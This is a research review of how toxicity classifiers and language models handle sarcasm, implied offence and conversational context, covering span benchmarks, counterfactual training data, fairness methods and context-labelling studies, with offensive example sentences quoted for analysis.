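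The running example for SPEX is "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, as if each were praise, while SPEX identifies the double negative as a unit. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX was up to 20% better at predicting how a model's output would change when words or sentences were hidden than methods that don't account for interactions between them.

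Kang and colleagues didn't test SPEX on toxicity, but its ability to handle long inputs would matter for conversations. The message that called someone "inherently stupid" and the reply "Great argument!" could be analysed together, and a large interaction between "stupid" and "great" would point to sarcasm that can't be detected by editing the reply alone. However, with their settings, a single 30-word comment needs more than 10,000 runs of the classifier. SPEX also hides words behind a blank marker instead of replacing them with other words. Kim and colleagues found that blanks distort the result of classifiers, because such text is rare in their training data. In their "great fun" example, blanking the comma lowered the score from 0.979 to 0.890, although the comma hardly matters. Interaction scores also describe the classifier's behaviour, so they don't help with an insult that it fails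 to detect.

### Finding the phrase to edit

Another repair is to edit a whole phrase, such as replacing "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" with "sang" in Grice's review. This requires finding the phrase first, which *LaSEr-Edit* (2024) does with a language model. It prompts the model to find the smallest spans (stretches of text) whose change or deletion would make a passage non-toxic, and the prompt explicitly includes sarcasm. It also instructs the model to analyse only the continuation and not the text before it, which rules out many cases where the offence depends on context.

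For *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to highlight the spans of text that made a toxic comment toxic, and let them highlight nothing if the whole comment was to blame. Of the 7,939 training comments, 485 (6.1%) ended up without a span, according to *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021). *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports 1.8% for a second dataset, drawn from Twitter and Gab. *MIPT-NSU-UTMN at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) cites one explanation from the corpus description, which is that a sarcastic post can suggest that people of some origin are inferior without any particular words being responsible.

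These percentages are at best a rough guide to implied offence, because a comment also had no span if the annotators disagreed about which words to mark or thought it wasn't toxic. One comment without a span, "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove", is openly insulting.

The 91 teams in the SemEval competition did badly on comments where the annotators had marked no spans, because their systems tended to mark something anyway. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that its model did this on 295 of the 2,000 test comments. Each of these scored zero under the competition's rules, which lowered the model's score by nearly 15 points out of 100. The competition mostly rewarded recognising offensive words. The best system had an F1 of 70.83, and a simple list of words from the training data reached 64.98.

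*Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings* (Boudraa, Favre and Urena, 2025) presented a later benchmark specifically for implicit hate at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH). It tested small language models, with up to about a billion parameters, on the tweets from *Latent Hatred* and on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a large collection of posts with notes on the prejudice they imply. It also combined these two datasets with a third, made up of offensive text written by ChatGPT. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

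| Model | Parameters (millions) | *Latent Hatred* | Social Bias Inference Corpus | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| ModernBERT | 125 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 68.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 360 | 71.1 | 73.9 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,000 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.1 |
| HateBERT | 110 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| BERT-Base | 110 | 67.0 | 63.4 | 63.8 |

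Boudraa and colleagues conclude that a larger model isn't necessarily better at this size. They also found that ten training examples were nearly as good as the full dataset. With ten examples, the instruction-tuned SmolLM2-135M scored 64.0 on the *Latent Hatred* tweets and 68.2 on the other corpus, compared with 66.0 and 69.8 with the full dataset. However, small differences between models mean little. Another of their comparisons, also described as zero-shot, gives Llama 3.2 1B only 66.8 on the *Latent Hatred* tweets, or 68.5 for its instruction-tuned version.

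Scores around 70 are limited evidence that models can locate implicit hate, because the spans mostly mark something else. The benchmark's own example is a complaint that "Immigrants are taking all the jobs" and will soon leave none for the writer's own group. The correct spans are "Immigrants" and "jobs", which are the target and the topic. The offence lies in the claim that connects them, and both words are just as prominent in "Immigrants are creating all the jobs". The two main datasets also had no marked spans, so Boudraa and colleagues had one of OpenAI's GPT models create them. A high score therefore shows agreement with that model and not necessarily with people. In their error analysis, models often flagged "Non-binary is a concept for progressive people" as hateful and missed "Women are too emotional for politics", which suggests that they were reacting to charged words.

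*ParsHate* is a stricter test because its annotators marked the words that justified the label, and a character counted only if at least two of the three had marked it. For implicit hate, they marked the shortest metaphor, sarcastic phrase or cultural reference that conveyed the hostility, or the shortest hostile clause if there was none. The trained Llama 3 model had a span F1 of 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate. The annotators also agreed less on implicit spans, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.64 for explicit ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The implicit spans were also longer, and 43% contained the name of a person or other entity, compared with 13% of the explicit ones. The benchmarks differ in language and models as well as in labels, so the fall from about 70 to 14 has no single cause. Still, the *ParsHate* result is more relevant to phrase edits,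 which need the words that cause the offence and not just the name of its target.

### Editing the implied statement

The remaining option is to write out what the text implies and edit that instead. For the tweet about the rope, the implied statement might be "These clerics should be hanged". Replacing "hanged" with "heard" removes the threat, and an ordinary toxicity classifier is much more likely to detect that change. The two mocking cues in the "genius" sentence would likewise become one plain statement, "He is stupid", and a single edit would remove the insult. This approach also works for replies such as "Great argument!" if the model that writes the implied statement is given the conversation.

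The hard part then is writing the statement. If a model takes "Great argument!" literally and writes "Your argument is convincing", every later edit will be made to a compliment. The classifier can score a correct statement directly, so the edits are needed only to show which part of the meaning is offensive. Some remarks also have more than one plausible statement. For Grice's remark about the man who "hasn't been to prison yet", one statement would insult the man and another would insult his colleagues, so a careful system would need to produce both.

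## Does training on minimally edited examples teach a classifier meaning?

Researchers can also use edited texts to train a classifier. To make counterfactually augmented data, a person edits a text just enough to change its label. The classifier trains on both versions so that it can learn which words changed the label. Classifiers trained this way often do better on unfamiliar posts, but they also tend to wrongly flag more mentions of groups, and there is little evidence that the method helps with implicit hate.

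### Editing a text until its label flips

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, without making unnecessary changes. If films of one genre often get bad reviews, a classifier may learn to associate the genre with negative reviews. In an edited pair, both reviews usually mention the same genre but have opposite labels, so the genre no longer helps to predict the label.

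The table shows the accuracy of one of their classifiers, a bidirectional LSTM (an older type of neural network).

| Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

After training on original reviews alone, the classifier did little better than chance on the edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell less. The 92.0% result is weaker evidence than it looks because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews, so the classifier may partly have learned how they edit.

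Kaushik and colleagues also gave each review to two workers and compared where the two made changes. The overlap averaged only about 26%, falling from 42% in the shortest reviews to 16% in the longest. So even in film reviews, there was seldom a single set of words that determined the sentiment.

Changing one word can often make an open insult harmless. In the invented example "Our new neighbours are disgusting", replacing "disgusting" with "delightful" removes the insult, and the pair shows a classifier which word caused it. In "I'm sure your mother has put that report on the fridge", the insult is implied, because the sentence suggests that the report looks like a child's work. Changing "mother" to "father" or "fridge" to "wall" leaves the insult intact. A harmless version, such as "I'm sure your manager has read that report carefully", changes the person, the action and the place. A classifier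 could learn from this pair that "fridge" is an offensive word.

Adding sarcasm is easier than removing it. Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit, one of which was "suggesting sarcasm". One worker turned praise for a film's "deep" and "realistic" view into sarcasm by putting both adjectives in quotation marks and adding "(who are they kidding?)". But such an edit trains a classifier to rely on quotation marks and asides, and much sarcasm has neither.

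Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits are too simple, and used a language model to make larger ones. In sentiment analysis, training on these larger edits sometimes worked better than training on edits by people. Larger edits also suit implied offence better, but the more an edit changes, the harder it is to tell what made the original offensive by comparing the two versions.

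### More hate caught, more false alarms

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested the method on sexism and hate speech. They trained BERT and logistic regression, a simpler classifier based on word counts, either on original posts alone or on a mixture of original and edited posts. Edited posts made up half of the mixture for hate speech but only a quarter for sexism, because the sexism dataset had only edits that made sexist posts harmless.

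They then used two kinds of unfamiliar test data. One was a set of hateful and harmless posts, taken from other datasets, that contained words for groups. The other was HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases that includes many harmless mentions of groups. For sexism they used only the HateCheck cases with gendered words. Each cell in the table gives the figure for training on original posts, followed by the figure for training on the mixture. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

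| Test data | Task | Classifier | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with group words | Hate speech | BERT | 56% → 76% | 36% → 43% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Posts with group words | Hate speech | Logistic regression | 7% → 47% | 12% → 31% | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| Posts with group words | Sexism | BERT | 36% → 67% | 16% → 37% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Posts with group words | Sexism | Logistic regression | 29% → 44% | 19% → 29% | 0.51 → 0.56 |
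| HateCheck | Hate speech | BERT | 65% → 87% | 24% → 8% | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| HateCheck | Hate speech | Logistic regression | 53% → 72% | 45% → 50% | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| HateCheck | Sexism | BERT | 43% → 59% | 32% → 49% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| HateCheck | Sexism | Logistic regression | 35% → 68% | 32% → 60% | 0.44 → 0.53 |

F1 rose in all eight comparisons, but false alarms also rose in seven of them. For sexism on HateCheck, BERT caught 16 percentage points more of the sexist cases and flagged 17 points more of the harmless ones. It had become more likely to flag any text, and lowering its threshold could have had the same effect. In most of the other comparisons, the share of toxic cases caught rose clearly more than the false alarms did, so the classifiers did learn something useful.

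BERT's hate speech result on HateCheck is the exception, and a large one. Sen and colleagues looked at the cases that BERT classified correctly only after training on the edited data, and found friendly sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits changed words for feelings, which may be how the classifier learned that a group's name next to "adore" is harmless.

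The kind of edit also mattered. The easiest way to make a sexist post harmless is often to delete the word for women. Training on that pair then teaches the classifier to treat the word as the offence, the same shortcut that made earlier classifiers penalise "gay". Classifiers trained only on edits to group words generally had the most false alarms, and on HateCheck they did for both tasks. For hate speech, mixing these edits with others, such as adding a negation, reduced false alarms without lowering F1.

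### Edits by people and by language models

Editing by hand is slow; Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about five minutes for each review. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, therefore compared existing human edits with edits by the language models Polyjuice (based on GPT-2), Flan-T5 and ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on each set and tested them on several unfamiliar datasets. For hate speech, human edits gave the best results, with ChatGPT's a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

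The main problem was that many machine edits didn't remove the offence. Sen and colleagues checked 100 edits by each model for each task. ChatGPT failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits. Across all three models the failure rates were 57% and 70%, so the other two must have averaged about 80%. Flan-T5, for example, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which reverses the claim but keeps the sexist generalisation. Every machine edit entered the training data with the opposite label to its original, so this sentence became an example of harmless text.

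ChatGPT avoided many such failures by changing much more of the text. It altered about 12 tokens in a sexist post and 15 in a hateful one, compared with 2 and 7 for people. For example, it rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" to say that the writer had no preference between female and male ones. The comparison somewhat favored the human edits, because earlier researchers had removed faulty ones and nobody had done the same for the machine edits.

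digitalpolicy.ie's *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* describes a study that reached a different conclusion. It found that classifiers trained on a language model's rewrites could outperform those trained on human edits, and points out that minimal human edits can leave hateful content in place. The two results are compatible if the main requirement is that the label really changes, however many words that takes.

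### Keeping the score when the group changes

Garg and colleagues swapped group names for the opposite purpose, since they wanted the score to stay the same. They call this requirement counterfactual token fairness, and a classifier f meets it if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every version x′ with a different group's name, where ε is a small permitted difference.

Adding the swapped sentences to the training data, with their original labels, reduced the average score difference between the two versions of a harmless comment only from 0.140 to 0.127. A method called counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the classifier during training whenever the two versions get different scores, reduced it to 0.002 at its strictest setting. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both scored 0.14. The classifier still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones about as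 well as before.

The rule fails when a sentence is offensive about one group and harmless about another. Take the invented remark "Give the women ten extra minutes, they have to park." It relies on the stereotype that women are bad drivers. With "men" instead, it is just a remark about parking. If ε is zero, the two sentences must get the same score, so the classifier will either miss the insult or flag the harmless version. If ε is small but not zero, the classifier can get both right only when the threshold falls in the narrow gap between their scores. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They matter especially for implied offence, because there may be no insulting word to keep the score high when the group changes.

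Garg and colleagues found signs of this drawback. Among test comments that named groups, the strictest version of their classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary version caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary version missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, compared with none of the 20. Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the 83 misses.

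To avoid penalizing asymmetric pairs, they also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments. But the difference in scores on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. Training had made the classifier's internal representations of the names so similar that it could barely tell the groups apart in any sentence.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, proposed using GPT-2, an early language model, to choose the pairs. They used it to estimate how probable each sentence was, and required equal scores only if the swapped sentence was at least as probable as the original. They reasoned that GPT-2 had learned common stereotypes, so a stereotyped sentence should become less probable when it names a group the stereotype isn't about.

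The filter picks up stereotypes. The researchers hid the group's name in 500 posts from the social network Gab where the original name was the most probable of 77. Three of them then chose from four options and guessed the name correctly 75% of the time. With the filter, the classifier's F1 on a Gab dataset was 73.3, the same as BERT without fairness training, while the version that applied the penalty to all swaps in harmless posts scored 70.0. On posts from a white supremacist forum, the filtered version scored 82.0, compared with 78.5 and 77.6 for the other two.

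However, the filter didn't keep the groups distinct where the stereotype matters. On a test set of stereotyped sentences, swapping the group names changed the raw score by 2.22 with ordinary BERT and by only 0.75 with the filtered method trained on Gab. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count the lower figure as fairer, but it could equally mean that the classifier no longer distinguishes whom a stereotype is about. An earlier version of the work, *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), partly explains the result by noting that stereotyped content isn't always hateful.

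Researchers now also use language models to make the swaps. For *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a model produced 15,175 posts when it was free to choose the replacement and 21,562 when it had to choose from a list. A model that chooses freely can take context into account, but someone still has to decide whether the original and edited posts deserve the same label.

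### Machine-written examples for implicit hate

Supranes, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test of generated examples in *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Energy-based Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy*. They trained a classifier on 5,000 Reddit comments, then added 800 machine-written hateful examples and retrained it. They compared seven ways of generating these examples, most of which turn a harmless comment into a hateful one. In their own method, GENES, a language model generates rewrites, a hate speech classifier steers it towards hateful wording, and a similarity test rejects rewrites that differ too much from the original.

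All seven methods raised macro F1 on AbuseEval, a Twitter dataset with many open insults, from 0.696 to between 0.729 and 0.750. On tweets from *Latent Hatred*, all seven lowered it, from 0.681 to between 0.563 and 0.636. With GENES, recall on those tweets rose from 0.76 to 0.93 but precision fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Half of the test tweets were harmless, so these figures imply that the share of harmless tweets flagged rose from about 39% to about 70%.

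The generated examples help explain this. GENES turned "You could just stay in your state" into "You could stay in your own state and be d*mb". The original could be a veiled insult in some conversations, but the edit adds an open one, and a classifier trained on such pairs learns to detect open insults. Supranes and colleagues also point to a difference in labels, since *Latent Hatred* counts attacks on social groups as hateful, while many of the generated examples insult an individual. When they steered GENES with a classifier trained on *Latent Hatred*, macro F1 recovered to 0.654, still below the result without any added examples. Only half of the hateful test tweets were implicit, and the scores combine them with the explicit ones.

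In *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to rewrite about 51,000 openly harmful posts as implicit hate. Both versions of each post are harmful, so the rewriting does not flip the label. The purpose is to show the classifier that a post can still be harmful without the offensive words.

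At first, BERT couldn't learn from the data at all, whether the rewrites were added to the originals or replaced them. Almohaimeed and colleagues suggest that many rewrites were too subtle, such as a remark that people from some country "need to take more responsibility", which may not be hateful without more context.

Rewriting worked better when the researchers limited it to training examples that seemed to be causing mistakes. To find them, the researchers collected 500 carefully labelled texts, noted which ones BERT misclassified, and looked for similar training examples whose labels matched BERT's wrong answers. They report an improvement of up to 12.9 F1 points, but for an approach that also uses GPT-4o to correct labels, so it doesn't show how much the rewrites contributed. If many of the original labels were wrong, correcting them could account for much of the gain.

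*Labels or Input?* (2025) reports a more positive result for memes. Adding harmless counterparts of hateful memes to the training data improved F1. But when people checked a model's hatefulness ratings, most of their disagreements with it were about indirect or context-dependent hate. A model that misjudges such cases also can't reliably write harmless counterparts for them.

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) presents CADET, a system that makes the edit inside the classifier instead of in the text. It tries to separate a post's hateful intent from its style, then varies the style while keeping the intent fixed. With this method, no one has to find the right words to change, but it assumes that the intent can be recovered from the post. CADET outperformed earlier methods at detecting hate across explicit and implicit styles.

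## How often does the surrounding conversation change the judgement?

In a 2020 study, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found a Wikipedia reply, "Great argument!", that reads as sarcasm only because it answers an insult. How much this matters for detection depends on how common such comments are, and nobody had published even basic statistics on that before the study.

### Two experiments on Wikipedia

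Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the thread's title and the message the comment replied to, called the parent. Three people in each group judged each comment, and their average verdict became its label.

The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only with context and four only without it, so the total number labelled toxic rose from 11 to 16. Any two sets of three raters will disagree about some comments, and the experiment had no control in which both groups saw the same thing to measure that disagreement. It is also uncertain whether context makes a toxic label more likely overall. If context were equally likely to change a label in either direction, 13 changes would split at least this unevenly about 27% of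 the time.

In the second, much larger experiment, one group of crowdworkers judged 10,000 comments with the parent comment and title, and another group judged 10,000 different comments without them. The first group rated 1.5% of its comments toxic and the second rated 0.6% toxic, a gap too wide to be due to chance.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then used these comments to test whether classifiers benefit from context. They graded every classifier against labels from people who had seen the context. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 50% is chance. Joining the parent comment to the reply raised Perspective API's AUC from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the gain wasn't statistically significant. Versions of BERT trained on the new data stayed between 73% and 76% with or without the parent comment. The researchers concluded they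 had no evidence that context helps classifiers.

### How a small subset disappears in an average

Their main explanation was that context-sensitive comments are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 test comments were context-sensitive, for example, an improvement on those 50 could be hard to see in the overall score.

| Classifier | Correct on 950 ordinary comments | Correct on 50 context-sensitive comments | Overall accuracy |
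|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply only | 855 (90%) | 15 (30%) | 87.0% |
| Also reads the parent | 855 (90%) | 30 (60%) | 88.5% |
| Also reads the parent, which sometimes misleads it | 836 (88%) | 30 (60%) | 86.6% |

Doubling the accuracy on context-sensitive comments raises overall accuracy by only 1.5 points. If adding context also causes a few mistakes on ordinary comments, overall accuracy falls and context appears harmful.

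But rarity doesn't fully explain the Wikipedia result. AUC gives the toxic comments as much total weight as the harmless ones, however few there are. In the first experiment, 9 of the 16 comments that people found toxic in context were toxic only in context, so a classifier that understood conversations should have gained a lot. A shortage of examples is a more likely cause. Each training set labelled in context contained only about 90 toxic comments, too few to teach a model how replies relate to their parent comments, and each test set contained about 30, too few to detect a modest improvement.

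### Measuring sensitivity post by post

Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, compared judgements of the same 10,000 posts. The posts came from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites that already had labels from people who hadn't seen the parent. Five new raters per post judged them with the parent. The researchers defined a post's context sensitivity as

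δ = s(without context) − s(with context)

where s is the share of raters who found the post toxic. A positive δ means that context made the post seem less toxic. One reply that accused someone of "innate bigotry and racism" went from 70% to 0% once raters saw that it answered a complaint about foreigners ruining the environment. "Oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" went the other way, from 36.6% to 80%.

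The score stayed the same for 66.1% of posts, fell with context for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. After the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no labels, context changed the label for 5.3% of posts, almost exactly the proportion in the small Wikipedia experiment.

Many of the smaller changes in score are probably noise. Xenos and colleagues report that ten people originally rated each post. If 5% of people would call a post toxic whatever its context, a group of ten and a group of five would still produce different scores about half the time.

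They also ran Perspective API on the posts, with and without the parent added. The parent clearly reduced its average error only when they left out posts whose score had changed by less than 0.2. Context can't improve the prediction for a post whose meaning doesn't depend on it, and such posts make up most of the full dataset. Perspective may also have improved on the context-sensitive posts without understanding the context. Most of them seemed less toxic in context, so adding a harmless parent could have brought its score closer to the right answer just by diluting the offensive words. Its error was also larger on more sensitive posts, with or without the parent, probably because the people who labelled its training data hadn't seen any context.

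Since context-sensitive posts are rare, Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to find them by predicting δ from the reply alone. Adding the parent didn't improve its predictions. They suggest that readers can already tell from a reply such as "NO!!" that its meaning depends on something earlier. They then used the model to select 250 posts from a pool of about two million, and new raters judged these in context. The share that were context-sensitive, by a looser standard than a changed label, was 39.6%, compared with 17.2% of 250 random posts. Such a model could help researchers build better training sets, or help moderators decide when to open the rest of the thread.

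It is less promising for implied offence. Most large values of δ come from posts that look toxic alone and harmless in context, so the model could do well by learning to recognise those posts, without selecting ones like "Great argument!".

### Why the studies disagree on direction

Context made Wikipedia comments seem more toxic and news comments less so. Xenos and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the 2020 study, but the effect was in the opposite direction. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) counted the labels again for 9,903 of the news comments and found that 7.2% were toxic according to the original raters but only 1.2% according to those who saw the parent comment.

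One possible reason is that Xenos and colleagues compared labels from different people. They took the labels without context from the existing dataset and collected the labels with context through the crowdwork company Appen, from workers with a record of high accuracy. If the new workers were more lenient, toxicity ratings would have fallen even if nobody had read the parent comment.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) analyses a dataset that avoids most of this problem. The same group of annotators judged a set of tweets alone and then, three months later, with up to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, and 81% of those changes were from toxic to harmless. Context can therefore make text seem less toxic even when the group of annotators stays the same, although using different annotators may have exaggerated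 the drop in the news comments.

One of the researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose label had changed and decided that context had been necessary in 55% of cases. In another 31%, the annotators had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in the remaining 14% the tweet was unclear either way. By this count, about 6.6% of all the tweets were context-sensitive, which is again close to 5%.

The 250-comment experiment doesn't support another possible explanation, that too few Wikipedia comments looked toxic alone for context to clear many of them. When context was added, 4 of the 11 comments that had looked toxic were no longer judged toxic, while 9 of the other 239 were. At those rates, the share of news comments judged toxic would have risen from 7.2% to about 8% instead of falling to 1.2%, though the rates come from very few comments.

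The kind of language in the sample is a more convincing reason. Anuchitanukul and colleagues looked more closely at 250 of the tweets. Most of those whose label changed to harmless had a neutral context, and they often used swearwords for emphasis. For example, one writer replied to news of a man found inside a python by swearing happily about mongooses killing snakes. Tweets whose label changed to toxic mostly followed hostile messages, and about 13% of the toxic examples were sarcasm that needed the context. With context, people are less likely to judge harmless swearing as toxic and more likely to notice implied offence, so the overall direction of change depends on which is more common in the sample.

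Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that raters ignored long contexts, so they showed only one earlier comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. That question may also have affected the judgements by making raters look harder for hostility.

The direction of the change can vary even within one dataset. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements of posts about eight social groups, with and without a surrounding conversation. Adding the conversation tended to shift judgements towards toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and towards harmless for posts about the other five groups. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and the researchers asked it for both harmful and harmless ones, so these results are weak evidence of how often context matters online.

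### Classifiers designed for conversations

Anuchitanukul and colleagues also tested whether classifiers do better when they process the earlier messages separately from the post being judged, instead of joining them into one long text. One design compresses all the earlier messages into a single summary, and another processes them in order. The table gives F1 for the toxic class on the tweets and on a Reddit dataset whose annotators marked which toxic posts needed context.

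| Test posts | Reply only | Texts joined | Single summary | Read in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 | 0.400 |
| Tweets whose label changed | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| All Reddit posts | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.510 | 0.525 |
| Toxic Reddit posts that needed context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.576 | 0.681 |

Joining the texts, as most earlier researchers had done, usually made the results worse, partly because BERT cuts off long inputs. Reading the messages in order greatly improved the score on the Reddit posts that needed context. All of those posts are toxic, so the F1 scores imply that recall rose from 39% to 52%. The score on all Reddit posts also rose slightly, which suggests that the classifier wasn't just flagging more of everything.

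The tweets whose labels changed are a harder test, and every design did poorly on them. About 16.5% were toxic in context, so flagging them all would have given an F1 of 0.28, higher than any score in that row. Training only on machine-written examples, which used toxic words with harmless meanings and polite words with toxic ones, raised F1 on these tweets to 0.449. But it lowered F1 on all tweets to 0.237, probably because the classifier had learned to treat swearwords as a sign that a tweet was harmless.

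*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by two to six points, and others in which context made no difference or made detection worse.

### Language models given the conversation

Input length is no longer much of an obstacle. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) gave two open language models every comment in a GitHub thread up to the first toxic one, and cut only threads longer than about 32,000 tokens. The models were used to forecast toxicity, which is a different task from judging a reply. For judging replies, the 2020 finding still holds in a narrower form. Adding the conversation to every comment doesn't reliably improve detection, but the right context can help with posts that need it.

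All four language models tested in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) missed the toxicity of "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the researchers explained that it referred to a Serbian politician who had struggled in an interview. Adding short descriptions of the video or post under discussion raised recall by 12 points on average, though the models may simply have flagged more text, whether or not it was toxic.

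*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) also reports substantial gains from adding the parent tweet's text and other information about it. But the study's labels came from Perspective API, so the results show that the parent tweet helps predict Perspective's labels, which may differ from the judgements of people who read both tweets.

Tests with human labels are less encouraging. Suvarna and colleagues found that existing moderation tools and language models averaged 63.6% accuracy on their whole dataset and 59.6% on the posts with conversations. A Llama model they trained on the dataset did 9% better on those posts. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label nearly 3,000 Reddit comments while reading part of the thread, usually about five comments. Language models identified what the comments implied better than chance,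 but had a lot of room for improvement.

Yue and Vance made the largest comparison, running seven language models on news comments with and without the parent comment. The table shows the models' agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Model | Without the parent | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
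| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.29 |

No model improved when given the parent comment, but the comparison is biased against context. The human raters hadn't seen the parent comment, so a model that used it to interpret a reply correctly could agree with them less. The second column also covers only replies, while the first includes comments that open a thread.

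Yue and Vance therefore also used the labels that Xenos and colleagues had collected from people who saw the parent comment. In those labels, toxicity fell by 0.13 percentage points with each further level of replies. In Haiku's labels, also produced with the parent comment included, it rose by 1.92 points. Much of this false rise occurs because Haiku tends to misclassify direct address as hostility, and replies deep in a thread contain "you" more often. Without context, Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Including the parent comment made the false rise larger.

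Seeing a toxic parent comment also shifted the models' judgements in the opposite direction from people's. When human raters saw only the reply, they were 2.48 times as likely to find it toxic if it answered a toxic comment as if it answered a civil one. When they saw both comments, the ratio rose to 3.36. The same ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 for Haiku, from 1.67 to 1.28 for Gemma and from 1.70 to 0.98 for Qwen. Yue and Vance conclude that language models rate a toxic reply as milder when they see it next to a toxic parent comment. If the same is true of sarcasm, a model could be less likely to flag a sarcastic "Great argument!" when it is also shown the insult that the reply answered.

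## Can language models recognise sarcasm and implicature?

A language model that rates the reply "Great argument!" as harmless may have missed the sarcasm, or it may have recognised it but judged it too mild to count as toxic. Unlike a toxicity label, tests of implicature and sarcasm show which happened, because the model only has to identify what the speaker meant.

### Choosing what the speaker meant

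A typical implicature test gives a question, an indirect answer and a choice of interpretations. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used the simplest version, in which the answer always means yes or no. In one example, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies "I have to work". The researchers added "which means no" to one copy of the exchange and "which means yes" to another. A model passed if it gave the correct copy the higher probability. The researchers couldn't see the probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they had those models write "yes" or "no".

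People averaged 86.2% on 600 of these exchanges, where guessing would give 50%. Models that had only learned to predict text scored between 51% and 61% without examples. GPT-4 scored 81.8%, and 86.5% when the prompt included five worked examples with written reasoning. The reasoning helped with answers such as "You can't rely on it" when someone asks whether there is a bus to the station. GPT-4 had taken this to mean no, but with reasoning it usually concluded that there was a bus, though an unreliable one. Implicatures that depend on the situation remained harder for GPT-4 than those with a nearly fixed meaning, such as "some" implying "not all".

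An insult seldom amounts to a simple yes or no, and two tests from 2026 cover a wider range of meanings. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) uses 271 implicatures, including 144 from short constructed dialogues and 50 from recorded conversations. Models had to say whether the implied statement was true and notice when a speaker cancelled it. For example, a speaker who lives near a golf course seems to play there, until they add that the house is taking up their time. Models did worse than people at this too, especially in natural conversation.

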